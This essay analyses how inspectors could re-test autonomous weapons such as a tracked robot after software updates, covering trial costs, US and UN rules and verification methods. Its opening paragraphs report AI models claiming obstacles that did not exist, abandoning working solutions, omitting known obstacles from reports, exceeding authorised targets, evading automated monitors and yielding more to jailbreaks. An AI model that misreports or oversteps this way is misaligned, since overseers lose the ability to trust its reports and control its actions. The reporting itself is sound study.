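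OpenAI found the problem because its researchers complained that Astra was reporting obstacles that did not exist and abandoning solutions that worked. One project was stuck for days until the staff switched to another model. The company's automated monitors had not flagged most of these sessions. According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI could not establish the exact cause. It found no evidence that the model was underperforming as part of a strategy.

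The same model, GPT-6 Astra, improved in another respect. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, again got worse in some respects. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports OpenAI's finding that the model scored much like its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and then adjusted when it refuses requests.

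A language model that writes code is very different from a robot's vision software, so none of these percentages applies to the robot. But a robot whose software includes a language model to interpret orders could have a similar fault. It might treat the same man differently if the mission order called the area a "hostile sector" instead of "District 4". Inspectors who had always used neutral wording in their trials would miss this fault. They would have to add new tests for each version as well as repeat the old ones, and complaints from the robot's operators might be the best guide to which tests to add.

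### Weapons that keep learning

Wallach thinks that weapons that constantly learn are impossible to re-test, and that it is foolhardy to field a weapon that can alter its own programming. If the tracked robot adjusted its weights after every patrol, re-testing would indeed be impossible in practice. A fleet of 200 robots would soon be running 200 different versions, none of which matched the hash from the trial. Inspectors could test a copy of one robot's software, but the robot's own software would have changed again by the time they had a result.

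Testers might test the learning process by giving several copies of the robot's software different experiences and checking that all of them still spared people who surrendered. But they would have to anticipate what the robots would experience, including what the enemy might teach them. Fighters who repeatedly faked surrender could train a robot to ignore raised hands, even if nobody changed its code.

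A state can avoid this problem by freezing the weights before it fields its robots. The robots could still record their patrols, and engineers could use the recordings to retrain the software at a depot and release it as a new version with its own hash. The robots could not adapt during a battle, and inspectors would still have to test each new version. A treaty could therefore require frozen weights without forbidding machine learning. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing a robot's weights before and after a patrol, as long as no authorised update came in between.

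Even when a robot's weights are frozen, its decisions can depend on data that changes during a mission. The "guilt" value in Arkin's governor could rise, for example, and a robot might also keep a map of places where it had come under fire. Inspectors would need to know what can change and by how much, and include the extremes in their trials.

### How often military software changes

The fastest documented examples come from the war in Ukraine. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, told an interviewer that Ukrainian software updates come in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks, Fortune (2026) reported in April. An essay he wrote with Isaac Flanagan, which Hvylya summarises, gives two weeks for software. These figures differ by at least a factor of two, so they are best read as rough estimates. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing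 Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project, told a Kyiv forum in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months. She was probably describing whole generations of equipment.

Many of these changes happen outside the factory. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports that most Ukrainian drone makers send technicians to the front to gather information and make upgrades, and that "there is no such thing as a final product". In TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps argues that every unit should have its own drone laboratory. Production is also spread over many workshops, and a new system can go from prototype to the front within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). An inspectorate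 might therefore find several versions of one drone in service on the same day, including some that the manufacturer has never seen.

Russia appears to work differently. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in Dagens' *Ukraine's drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard*, Russia has concentrated on mass-producing existing models, partly because its military leaders resist change. The article does not report how often Russia updates its software. Inspection would be easier if thousands of identical drones ran the same version.

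None of these sources gives the share of updates that affect target recognition. Jamming forces drone makers to keep changing their radios and navigation, and much of that work may not affect recognition. Weekly updates therefore don't necessarily change how a weapon discriminates every week, but the Patriot case is a reason not to assume that a timing or memory change is harmless.

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo of 9 January 2026, the head of the department (formerly the US Defense Department) ordered its AI office to arrange for vendors' latest AI models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. The department is to treat the ability to meet this goal as a main criterion when it buys models. The 30 days run from a model's release, so the goal does not commit the department to a new model every month. It applies to commercial models, and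 the memo sets no such deadline for the software inside a missile or an armed robot.

What the memo says about testing may matter more to inspectors than its deadline, because a government that wants to do less of its own testing is unlikely to wait for a foreign inspector to test. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

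Crewed aircraft get new software less often. The managers of the American F-35 fighter planned to release new software every six months, and around 2020 the Pentagon's testing office reported that changes meant to add abilities or fix faults often disrupted functions that had worked before. This supports Wallach's first point, and it happened in one of the world's best-funded weapons programmes. Civil regulators can take longer still, with delays that few armies would accept in wartime. After two crashes, the American aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020, while Boeing corrected its flight-control software and the authority reviewed the changes, along with wiring and pilot training.

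### What testing every version would take

If inspectors repeated the full surrender trial for every version of the tracked robot, each version would require 120,000 live trials. At an assumed 100 trials a day, that would take 1,200 days, or more than three years. If the owner released a version every month, about 39 newer versions would have come out by the time the inspectors finished their report on the first. To finish within a month, they would need to stage 4,000 surrenders a day, and each result would still arrive just as the next version replaced the tested one.

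If each live trial cost $500 for the range, volunteers and staff, which is only a guess, testing one version would cost $60 million, and testing a new version every month would cost $720 million a year. The United States could pay that for one important weapon. Wallach's claim that no military could support such testing is too strong for a single weapon, but it looks right for a whole arsenal, and for almost any smaller state.

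If 20 states each had five types of autonomous weapon and updated every type monthly, a treaty body would have to carry out 1,200 certifications a year. At 120,000 trials each, that makes 144 million live trials. The body would need about 3,900 teams, each staging 100 trials every day of the year. At $500 a trial, the testing would cost $72 billion a year.

Before the Covid pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, carried out about 240 inspections of chemical industry sites a year. Its whole annual budget is roughly €80 million. Carrying out 1,200 certifications would require five times as many visits. A larger organisation might manage that, but the time each certification takes is a much bigger obstacle. The convention limits most industry inspections to between one and four days, because inspectors can check records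 and take samples in that time. They could not measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in four days, at least not with live trials.

Every input in the calculation is an assumption, and the total changes in proportion to each of them. Halving the number of states halves the work. But some inputs could change much more than others:

| Assumptions | Certifications a year | Live trials a year | Teams needed |
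|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states, five types each, monthly updates, 40 combinations of conditions | 1,200 | 144 million | 3,900 |
| 10 states instead of 20 | 600 | 72 million | 2,000 |
| Weekly updates | 5,200 | 624 million | 17,000 |
| One full re-test a year for each type | 100 | 12 million | 330 |
| Certification only for daylight in an open street | 1,200 | 7.2 million | 200 |
| Daylight in an open street, and one full re-test a year | 100 | 600,000 | 16 |

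The number of full re-tests, the breadth of the owner's claim and the required failure rate make the most difference. A failure limit of one in 10,000 would multiply every figure for trials and teams by ten.

Frequent re-testing would also give bad software more chances to pass. A version that sits exactly at the limit in one combination and never fails in the others has a 5% chance of passing. If the owner submitted 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. To bring that down to 5%, inspectors would need about 5,450 clean trials in each combination instead of 3,000.

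An organisation like the one in The Hague, which has about 500 staff, could staff sixteen teams. But the certificate would then cover only an open street in daylight, and for up to a year the owner would have to either leave the robot's software unchanged or deploy versions that no outside tester had fully tested.

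## Deciding which updates require a new review

An owner that cannot wait a year for the next full re-test will want to send some updates straight to its robots. Inspectors could allow this if they had a rule for deciding which updates need a new review. Any such rule will hold up some harmless updates and let some harmful ones through.

Suppose the owner of the tracked robot issues 50 updates a year, and five of them make it worse at recognising surrender. If inspectors review all 50, they delay 45 harmless updates. If they read the release notes and pick 15 for review, including four of the five harmful ones, they delay only 11 harmless updates, but one harmful update reaches all 200 robots in the fleet. Delaying a harmless update can also lead to deaths, for example if it repairs the radio link an operator uses to call off an attack.

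### What the United States requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing after every change, but requires new approval from senior officials only for some.

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must check that any change has not degraded "critical safety features". They must use the best methods the department has, including automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The 2012 version of the directive called for a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the changed weapon to find what the change has broken. The 2023 version has the same purpose but does not use the term.

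The tests must also identify new "operating states". For the tracked robot, these might be searching, tracking a person, holding fire and attacking. A table called the state transition matrix describes how the weapon can move between states. If an update let the robot go from searching to attacking without tracking first, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order a new test of the whole weapon.

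This approach suits ordinary code better than neural networks. Retraining a detector may leave every state and permitted transition unchanged but still cause the robot to switch from tracking a man to attacking him when he has his hands up. Testers would look for this only if they classed recognising surrender as a critical safety feature, a term the directive does not define.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into one of a few exempt categories. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by attacking objects are exempt, but the tracked robot would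 not be, because it attacks people.

The military service that owns the weapon has to submit it for approval, so in practice the service is the first to judge whether a new version differs substantially. It may ask a Pentagon working group for advice but does not have to. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a toolkit for responsible military AI, offers some guidance. Its reasons to update an assessment include new functions, training data outside the original scope, and shifts in the conditions of use, and it says such changes can restart the formal review.

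The directive also covers changes outside the software. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must confirm that somebody is monitoring its environment, input data and use for changes that could cause failures. That monitoring might detect that enemy soldiers have started surrendering in a new way, even if the robot has not changed.

These rules may soon change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which cites The Washington Post. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* adds that Trump's memorandum allowed 90 days, so the deadline was no later than 28 September.

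Other states publish less about how they handle changes. British military lawyers review a weapon at several stages of its purchase, and again if the weapon or its intended use changes. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews has the broadest rule, covering any approved weapon that the state later modifies. Few states could follow that rule literally for software that changes every week.

### What the Geneva experts wrote, and what survived

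The United Nations expert group in Geneva tried to agree on a common standard. Under its provisional draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), each state "should" review modifications to its own weapons that "have a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions", or on the weapons' anticipated effects. The draft also called for states to test autonomous weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understood what the weapons could and could not do.

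Another clause would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters, but elsewhere it lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. The clause would therefore stop the tracked robot from extending its own patrol into the next district. It would not clearly stop the robot from adjusting the weights it uses to recognise people, as long as its official target type remained "enemy fighter".

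On 3 September 2026 the group's chair circulated a revised draft. He told delegates that it used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Lawyers usually call something material if it is important enough to affect a decision, but that is no easier to measure than whether something has changed "substantially". The draft also replaced "should" with "must" in the paragraph on legal reviews.

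That afternoon, delegations objected to the clause on modifications. The United States said it "cannot accept" the clause. Russia asked the group to delete a sub-paragraph it considered redundant, but the automatic United Nations transcript omits the letter identifying it. Britain said the clause should address how a modification affects the weapon's ability to be used lawfully, rather than whether the modification itself complies with the law of war. A wider camera lens, for instance, is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself.

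Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central" and suggested that it refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. This wording would suit inspectors better than the December version, because they certify a robot for stated operating conditions and could check whether an update changes those conditions. For example, a robot that was safe in smoke before an update might be safe only in clear air afterwards.

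The group adopted its final report after long closed-door talks. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair told the United Nations the following week that the report also requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. But Human Rights Watch found that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability had been removed.

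It is less clear whether the other clauses survived. According to a UN transcript, Turkey still referred to paragraphs on legal reviews and mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, but it did not mention machine learning or the review of modified weapons. The chair did not mention them either in his summary the following week, and Human Rights Watch lists neither clause among the deletions.

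The deleted words matter for updates. During the debate, a speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Without such records, inspectors could not compare a robot's decisions before and after an update. Israel objected that it was unclear what standard "traceable" set or how it related to the law of war. That is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but delegates could have met it with a definition like Nottingham's. The American objection is harder to understand, because the Pentagon's directive lists "traceable" and "reliable" among its principles for military AI.

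### Can anyone know that an impact is significant?

The expert group could use the December wording when it works on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, whatever the final report contains. Under that wording, the owner of the tracked robot would decide before any review whether an update had a significant impact. For some updates, however, only the tests in a review could show how large the impact was.

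An update that helps the radio resist jamming can affect targeting if the radio shares a processor with the camera software. The new code might cut the number of images the robot analyses from 20 a second to 12, and the robot could miss the moment when a man drops his rifle. Engineers can measure that slowdown on a workbench, without staging surrenders. If the radio has its own computer, inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that the targeting software has not changed, then check that the radio still delivers orders to stop.

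A retrained person detector is much harder to judge in advance. Suppose the owner retrains it on pictures of winter camouflage, finds that accuracy on a standard set of images rises from 97% to 97.4%, and concludes that the update has no significant impact on recognizing surrender. If the set contains 300 images of people surrendering and the new version gets them all right, the owner has shown only that the failure rate on such images is below about 1 in 100, while the limit is 1 in 1,000. The evidence is too weak to show whether the impact is significant.

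Lowering the firing threshold changes only one number, so the owner could describe it as a change of settings rather than a modification. For example, a robot that had to be 90% certain that a person was an enemy fighter before it attacked might now need to be only 80% certain. But engineers can estimate the effect before any live trial by counting the people in old recordings whom the software scored between 80% and 90%. If 10,000 recorded people include 150 in that range, and 40 of the 150 were civilians, the new setting would have exposed those 40 to attack. The estimate holds only up to the first decision that the new threshold changes, because people scatter once the robot fires, and the recording no longer shows what the robot would see.

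Inspectors could avoid guessing about effects by basing the rule on which parts had changed. Any change to the weights, target data, thresholds or sensors would require a review, unless the owner showed that it could not lead to a new attack. For other changes, the owner would have to show only that the targeting software and its timing remained the same. This rule would send some harmless retraining to review, but inspectors could check most of the facts it depends on. The three updates would fare differently under each approach:

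| Update | December 2025 draft | American directive | Rule based on the changed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio fix | Probably no review | Software tests, but probably no senior approval | Check of hashes, timing and orders to stop |
| Retrained person detector | Depends on an impact nobody has measured | Software tests, and senior approval if the algorithms "substantially differ" | Review |
| Lower firing threshold | Review, if the owner counts a setting as a modification | Software tests, and senior approval only if the change falls outside the earlier one | Review, starting with old recordings |

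Small changes also add up. Suppose the certified version fails once in 2,000 surrenders, and each update raises the failure rate by a tenth. After eight updates, the robot fails about once in 930 surrenders and exceeds its limit. Testing each update against the one before would not help much, because even if inspectors knew the old rate exactly, they would need more than a million staged surrenders for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a tenth. They should therefore compare each new version with the last certified one, as the American directive does with approved weapons. The December draft does not specify which version to compare against.

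However the rule is worded, the owner knows most about an update and has the strongest reason to call it minor. A treaty body could require notice of every update, with its hash and a short description, and fully review a random sample of those the owner had labelled insignificant, so the owner would not know in advance which labels it might have to defend. If five harmful updates in a year carried that label and inspectors sampled a tenth of the updates labelled insignificant, they would have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. Sampling a quarter would raise the chance to 76%.

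### What civilian regulators do

In the United States, the maker of a typical medical device needs new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. The word "could" means that a plausible risk is enough to trigger a review, and nobody has to measure the effect first, which avoids the main difficulty with the Geneva draft. Under this standard, the tracked robot's retrained detector would immediately require a new review.

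It would also cover nearly every other retraining, and makers of medical AI had the same problem. In 2022 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, what could go wrong, and how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version. The maker may then release a version that passes the agreed tests without a new application. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules.

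With such a plan, the robot's owner could tell inspectors that it would retrain the detector each month to recognise new enemy uniforms. They would agree on the test scenes, the number of surrenders and the pass mark before either side knew how any version performed, which would remove most later arguments about significance. But medical regulators can inspect a company's records, and hospitals report injuries. If the robot wrongly shoots a man, there may be no one to report it. The plan would also cover only the changes the owner foresaw, and the enemy has every reason to force others.

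Car regulation offers a better model for tracking versions. United Nations Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, applies in many countries but not in the United States. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it manages software updates properly. It records each version, with data for checking that nobody has altered it, and assesses whether an update affects any approved system. If the update would affect the approval, the carmaker must return to the authority. Cars can also carry a software identification number, which an examiner can read through the standard diagnostic port.

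A treaty body could copy the register of versions almost unchanged. Inspectors would still need the hash as well as the identification number, because a dishonest owner could leave the old number on new software. The regulation also does not settle whom to trust, since the carmaker makes the first assessment of each update.

Aircraft makers use change-impact analysis to trace which parts of a system a software change can affect. Engineers check which functions and data depend on the changed code, how much memory and processing time remain, and whether the barriers between programs still hold. The results help determine whether the change counts as major or minor and which tests they must repeat. This analysis would work well for the radio fix but would reveal much less about the retrained detector, because engineers cannot trace the recognition of raised hands to a few particular weights.

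The analysis also depends on an accurate description of the change. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing raised the limit on how far a new flight-control function could move the aircraft's tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given regulators still contained the smaller figure. The function later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Arms inspectors could expect far less access to a foreign army than regulators had to Boeing.

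### Urgent repairs

The failure of the Patriot battery at Dhahran in February 1991 is a strong argument for letting updates through quickly, because the US Army had already written the software that would have prevented it. Congress's auditors reconstructed the sequence of events in 1992. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the system's aim drifted noticeably after eight hours of continuous use. Army officials assumed that their own crews did not run it for that long. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. A missile struck on 25 February, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

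The Army said the software reached Dhahran late because transport was hard to arrange in wartime. A five-day outside review conducted while the software was on its way would have added no delay. Today an army can send an update by radio in minutes, so an outside review might account for almost all of the delay. Dhahran is therefore a stronger argument against slow reviews now than it was in 1991.

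Crews could also have kept the error small without new software by restarting the system regularly, which reset its clock, but the warning didn't tell them how often to restart. A treaty could similarly let an owner restrict a faulty robot at once, by withdrawing it from markets or switching off its ability to attack on its own, and then submit the repaired software for review. Such limits carry a risk, because a weapon that doesn't fire can leave people unprotected. The Patriot at Dhahran killed no one by mistake, but it failed to protect the people behind it.

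For urgent repairs, inspectors could grant provisional approval for a few weeks while they tested the new version. The American directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, and the waiver clause sets no expiry date. The waiver does not cover the separate duty to test changes. An owner at war could call every update urgent, so a treaty would need to limit how many provisional approvals a weapon could receive in a year.

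Some critics consider even the existing American testing too slow. *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an opinion piece from AFCEA, an American military electronics association, objects to the directive's requirement for extensive testing after any software change and proposes using AI to eliminate software testing. AI could generate tests and run them faster. Replacing the tests with a prediction that an update is safe would be much riskier, because researchers who compared successive versions of language models found no warning sign that worked reliably across tasks.

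### Weapons that learn in service

A weapon that learns in service can change its behaviour without anyone issuing an update. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review of a new weapon but does not specify when learning turns an old weapon into a new one. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in 2017 that weapons that keep learning after deployment might need repeated reviews. The American directive requires testing after any change to a weapon that has passed its operational tests, with no exception for changes the weapon makes itself. Read literally, it would require a robot that adjusted its weights on every patrol to be retested after each one.

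Supporters of a ban on self-learning weapons would accept that outcome, but the lawyers Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued in 2023 that weapons reviews can deal with many of the concerns about autonomous weapons if states adapt the reviews to the technology. States could, for example, review the limits on learning instead of each thing learned. Lawyers and engineers would agree on what the weapon may learn, from which data and within what range, and separate software would block anything else. The tracked robot might be allowed to learn which streets are passable but not to change how it recognises people.

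The FDA's approach is a partial precedent because its plans can cover automatic updates, including those that leave different hospitals with different versions. For a weapon, however, the limits on updates would have to apply to its behaviour. A cap on how far each weight may move would be easy to enforce but would give little assurance, because many tiny shifts can together change a decision. Testing behaviour after each round of learning would bring back the repeated reviews the limits were meant to avoid. The approach therefore looks workable for navigation, where the robot can learn without changing the software that selects targets, but weak for target recognition.

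Turkey told the September talks that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for a human operator either. Reviewers do not need it, because a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 already allows for some wrong actions. But they do need the robot in the town to behave like the one they tested. The commander needs this too, because the duty to take precautions applies to each attack. If the commander knows that the way the robot recognises people has changed since its review, the old result is no longer a sufficient reason to switch it on.

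## Making each re-test cheaper

An updated robot needs new evidence, but it may not need another 120,000 staged surrenders. Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and industrial robots have found several ways to reuse part of an old test result. Each saves work by assuming something about the update, such as that it did not change the rules or that it affected only a few conditions. The savings depend on that assumption being true, so inspectors would need a way to check it.

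### Proving the rules once

Arkin's ethical governor separates the rules of engagement from the software that recognises people. If the governor is a small program that stays fixed, the owner can retrain the robot's vision without changing the rules. Engineers can also prove that a small program has a given property by model checking, in which a computer checks the property in every state the program can reach. A governor that received 20 yes-or-no facts, for example, would have about a million possible combinations of inputs. A computer could check them all, though there would be too many to try on a test range.

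The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher applied this to a robot designed by the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues. Before the robot moves, its "consequence engine" simulates each available action and scores what would happen to the people nearby and to the robot. In the basic design, safety scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into a hole 10. If some actions would leave the people safer than others, the robot takes the one that is safest for them. In Winfield's experiments, other small robots stood in for humans heading for a hole. The robot diverted a lone "human" every time. When there were two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

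In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a model checker to look for proof instead of percentages. They rewrote the engine in Java and replaced the laboratory with a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. One of the two humans fell in about 72% of the time. They did prove the narrower property that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

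They then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions and attached every possible set of four predicted outcomes to each, which makes 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action would too. This result would still hold with a new camera or in a new town, because it doesn't depend on either. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the predictions are right.

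By design, the guarantees in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". The researchers argue that nobody can guarantee what a machine will bring about in the real world without hiding many assumptions in the model. They prove instead that the machine never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, whatever information reaches it.

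Engineers could likewise prove that the tracked robot's governor never permits an attack on a target recorded as having surrendered. But if the vision software misclassified a surrendering man as an armed fighter, the governor could unlock the gun even though the proof was correct.

Inspectors therefore don't have to re-test the rules if a proved governor is unchanged, but they still have to run nearly all of the 3,000 trials in each combination, because those trials mainly measure whether the robot recognises a surrender. A proved governor is still worth having, because after an update inspectors could compare its hash with the old one and re-run the proof only if it had changed. Re-running the proof may be quick for a small program. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that the software for a simulated unmanned aircraft always picked the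 least unethical plan available. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to prove on a desktop computer, but the model had only 54 states, and they leave open how well the method scales. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full proof unrealistic for complete, complex systems.

Inspectors would also have to read the rules themselves. In the aircraft paper's first example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The text ranks a collision with a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the mildest, but the printed code reverses these ranks. This is presumably an error in the listing, since the paper reports that the aircraft turned off the runway as intended. But a program with the reversed ranks would keep the unmanned aircraft heading straight towards the crewed one, and a proof that the program always followed its ranking would still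 succeed.

The fixed layer also relies on its inputs keeping their meaning. If a retrained detector starts reporting "surrendered" only when both palms are visible, the governor's hash stays the same but the robot becomes more dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says a component may need only local re-testing if it keeps its "interface contract", the agreed form and meaning of what it passes on, but a changed interface can invalidate several claims elsewhere. The paper leaves the rules for telling these cases apart to future research.

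### Recorded encounters and worn-out tests

Inspectors can test a retrained detector most cheaply with a regression suite, a large set of recorded and simulated encounters that a computer replays for every new version. Filming surrenders is expensive, but replaying the footage costs very little. If an update made the robot miss raised hands in rain, inspectors could find out overnight. The recordings are useful only while the robot keeps the same sensors, because old footage doesn't show what a new camera would have recorded.

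A fixed set of encounters also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Suppose the owner submits a version, learns that it failed, changes something and tries again. Each result reveals a little about the set, and after enough rounds the owner may have a version that passes these encounters but is no better at any others. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the developers keep whichever changes score best.

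In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how much larger a test set must be to withstand this. Measuring one version's accuracy to within a percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, takes about 46,000 labelled examples. A set of 63,000 can serve 32 versions if the developers never learn the results. If they hear "pass" or "fail" after each version, the set needs nearly 157,000. The 32 answers can form 2³² different sequences, and because the developers might respond differently to each, the set has to be reliable for all of them. Reusing the set still takes far fewer examples than the two million needed for a fresh set each time.

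The same reasoning applies to the surrender limit. If the owner learned each month whether the new version had passed, a set that served 12 monthly versions would need about 11,300 encounters in each combination, or 452,000 in all. That is just under a third of the 1.44 million live trials that 12 separate tests would take. If the owner learned nothing from the results, the set would need only about 5,450 encounters in each combination, the same as for live trials. But inspectors could hardly hide the results, because an owner barred from fielding a version would know that it had failed.

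The calculation assumes that the owner learns only whether a version passed or failed. If the test ran on the owner's computer, the owner could copy every scene, so the inspectors would need a sealed computer like those proposed for comparing secret software. Renggli and colleagues have a separate team hold the test set and give it to the developers once it is used up. Inspectors could do the same, and the owner could then train on each retired set. Inspectors could also mix new scenes into an old set. If a version did much better on the old scenes than on equally hard new ones, its score probably came partly from tuning.

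Such calculations allow for a developer who is trying to beat the hidden test, so they require larger test sets than a cooperative developer would need. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) counts this as a limitation, but arms inspectors should allow for such a developer.

Simulation can add scenes that nobody has filmed. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe OpenSBT, a tool from their institute, fortiss in Munich, that automatically searches for situations where a driving system fails. Engineers have used it to test automatic emergency braking in two simulators. The paper argues that the same search could find jamming or deceptive images that defeat a military system, but lists this as a next step. Good results in simulation may not carry over to the physical machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes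 a robot arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed hardware limits.

### Carrying evidence over to the next version

Inspectors could save far more by repeating only the trials that an update could have affected. Suppose the robot has a routine that reconstructs the outline of a partly hidden body, and runs it only in smoke, when a person is in a doorway or rubble. The person may be surrendering alone or while comrades fight on, so the routine runs in four of the 40 combinations. If the owner changes only this routine, inspectors can run 12,000 trials instead of 120,000. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-related machine learning, likewise keeps a separate failure rate for each situation.

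The saving depends on the update leaving the other 36 combinations unaffected. The robot might mistake heavy rain for smoke and run the new routine where nobody expected it. Inspectors could replay the recordings from those 36 combinations on both versions and check that every output was identical. They could also stage 100 new surrenders in each, which would add 3,600 trials. If the update had raised the failure rate in one combination to one in 50, the 100 trials there would have an 87% chance of catching it. If the rate had risen to one in 200, still five times the limit, the chance would be only 39%.

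Even with this reduction, 12,000 trials take four months at 100 a day. In the earlier scenario of 20 states with five weapon types each and monthly updates, the inspectorate would need about 390 teams instead of 3,900, and would still spend $7.2 billion a year. An update that retrains the whole detector would get no reduction, since it could affect all 40 combinations.

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give partial credit in such cases. The assessor starts with a stated degree of confidence, and each result raises or lowers it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a cautious form of this method to driverless cars. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Driving 69 million miles without a death then shows, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human,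 compared with RAND's 275 million miles. When the maker updates the software, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million more, which is more than twice the original distance.

The paper's formula can be applied to the tracked robot. Suppose the old version held fire in all 3,000 trials in a combination, and the assessor had begun 90% confident that it failed at most once in 100,000 surrenders. To reach 95% confidence that the new version is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need these further trials without a failure:

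| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further trials in each combination |
|---|---|
| 99% or more | 0 |
| 95% | 240 |
| 90% | 950 |
| 80% | 1,760 |
| 50% | 3,240 |

An assessor who is only 50% sure would do better to ignore the old record and run the ordinary 3,000 trials. A longer record wouldn't help much, because we would expect a perfect record from an excellent old version whether or not the update spoiled it. If the old version had passed 10,000 trials instead of 3,000, the assessor who is 80% sure would still want about 1,800 more trials.

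The credit fails when an update does unforeseen harm. The assessor's 99% comes from a judgement about the change, and if that judgement is wrong, the table requires no new trials even if the robot is dangerous. A history of successful updates gives little protection. The driverless-car paper points out that a forecast based on past improvement cannot reflect a break in the trend caused by the latest change until the next failure.

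*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using assessors' beliefs about the old software as the starting point for the new gives over-optimistic predictions, even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose the old robot was either perfect or failed once in 100 surrenders. If it was imperfect, a trial of 3,000 surrenders would almost certainly have exposed it. If an update cut its failure rate to once in 900, it would still be over the limit but would have about a 4% chance of passing the same trial. An assessor who still expected any imperfect robot to fail once in 100 surrenders would wrongly treat a clean result as near-proof of perfection.

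The owner and its neighbours would also start with different levels of confidence in the update. If the owner is 99% sure of it, it will see no need for further trials, while a neighbour who is 80% sure will want about 70,000 trials across the 40 combinations. The formula can't be used to determine which of them is right.

### Monitors and staged release

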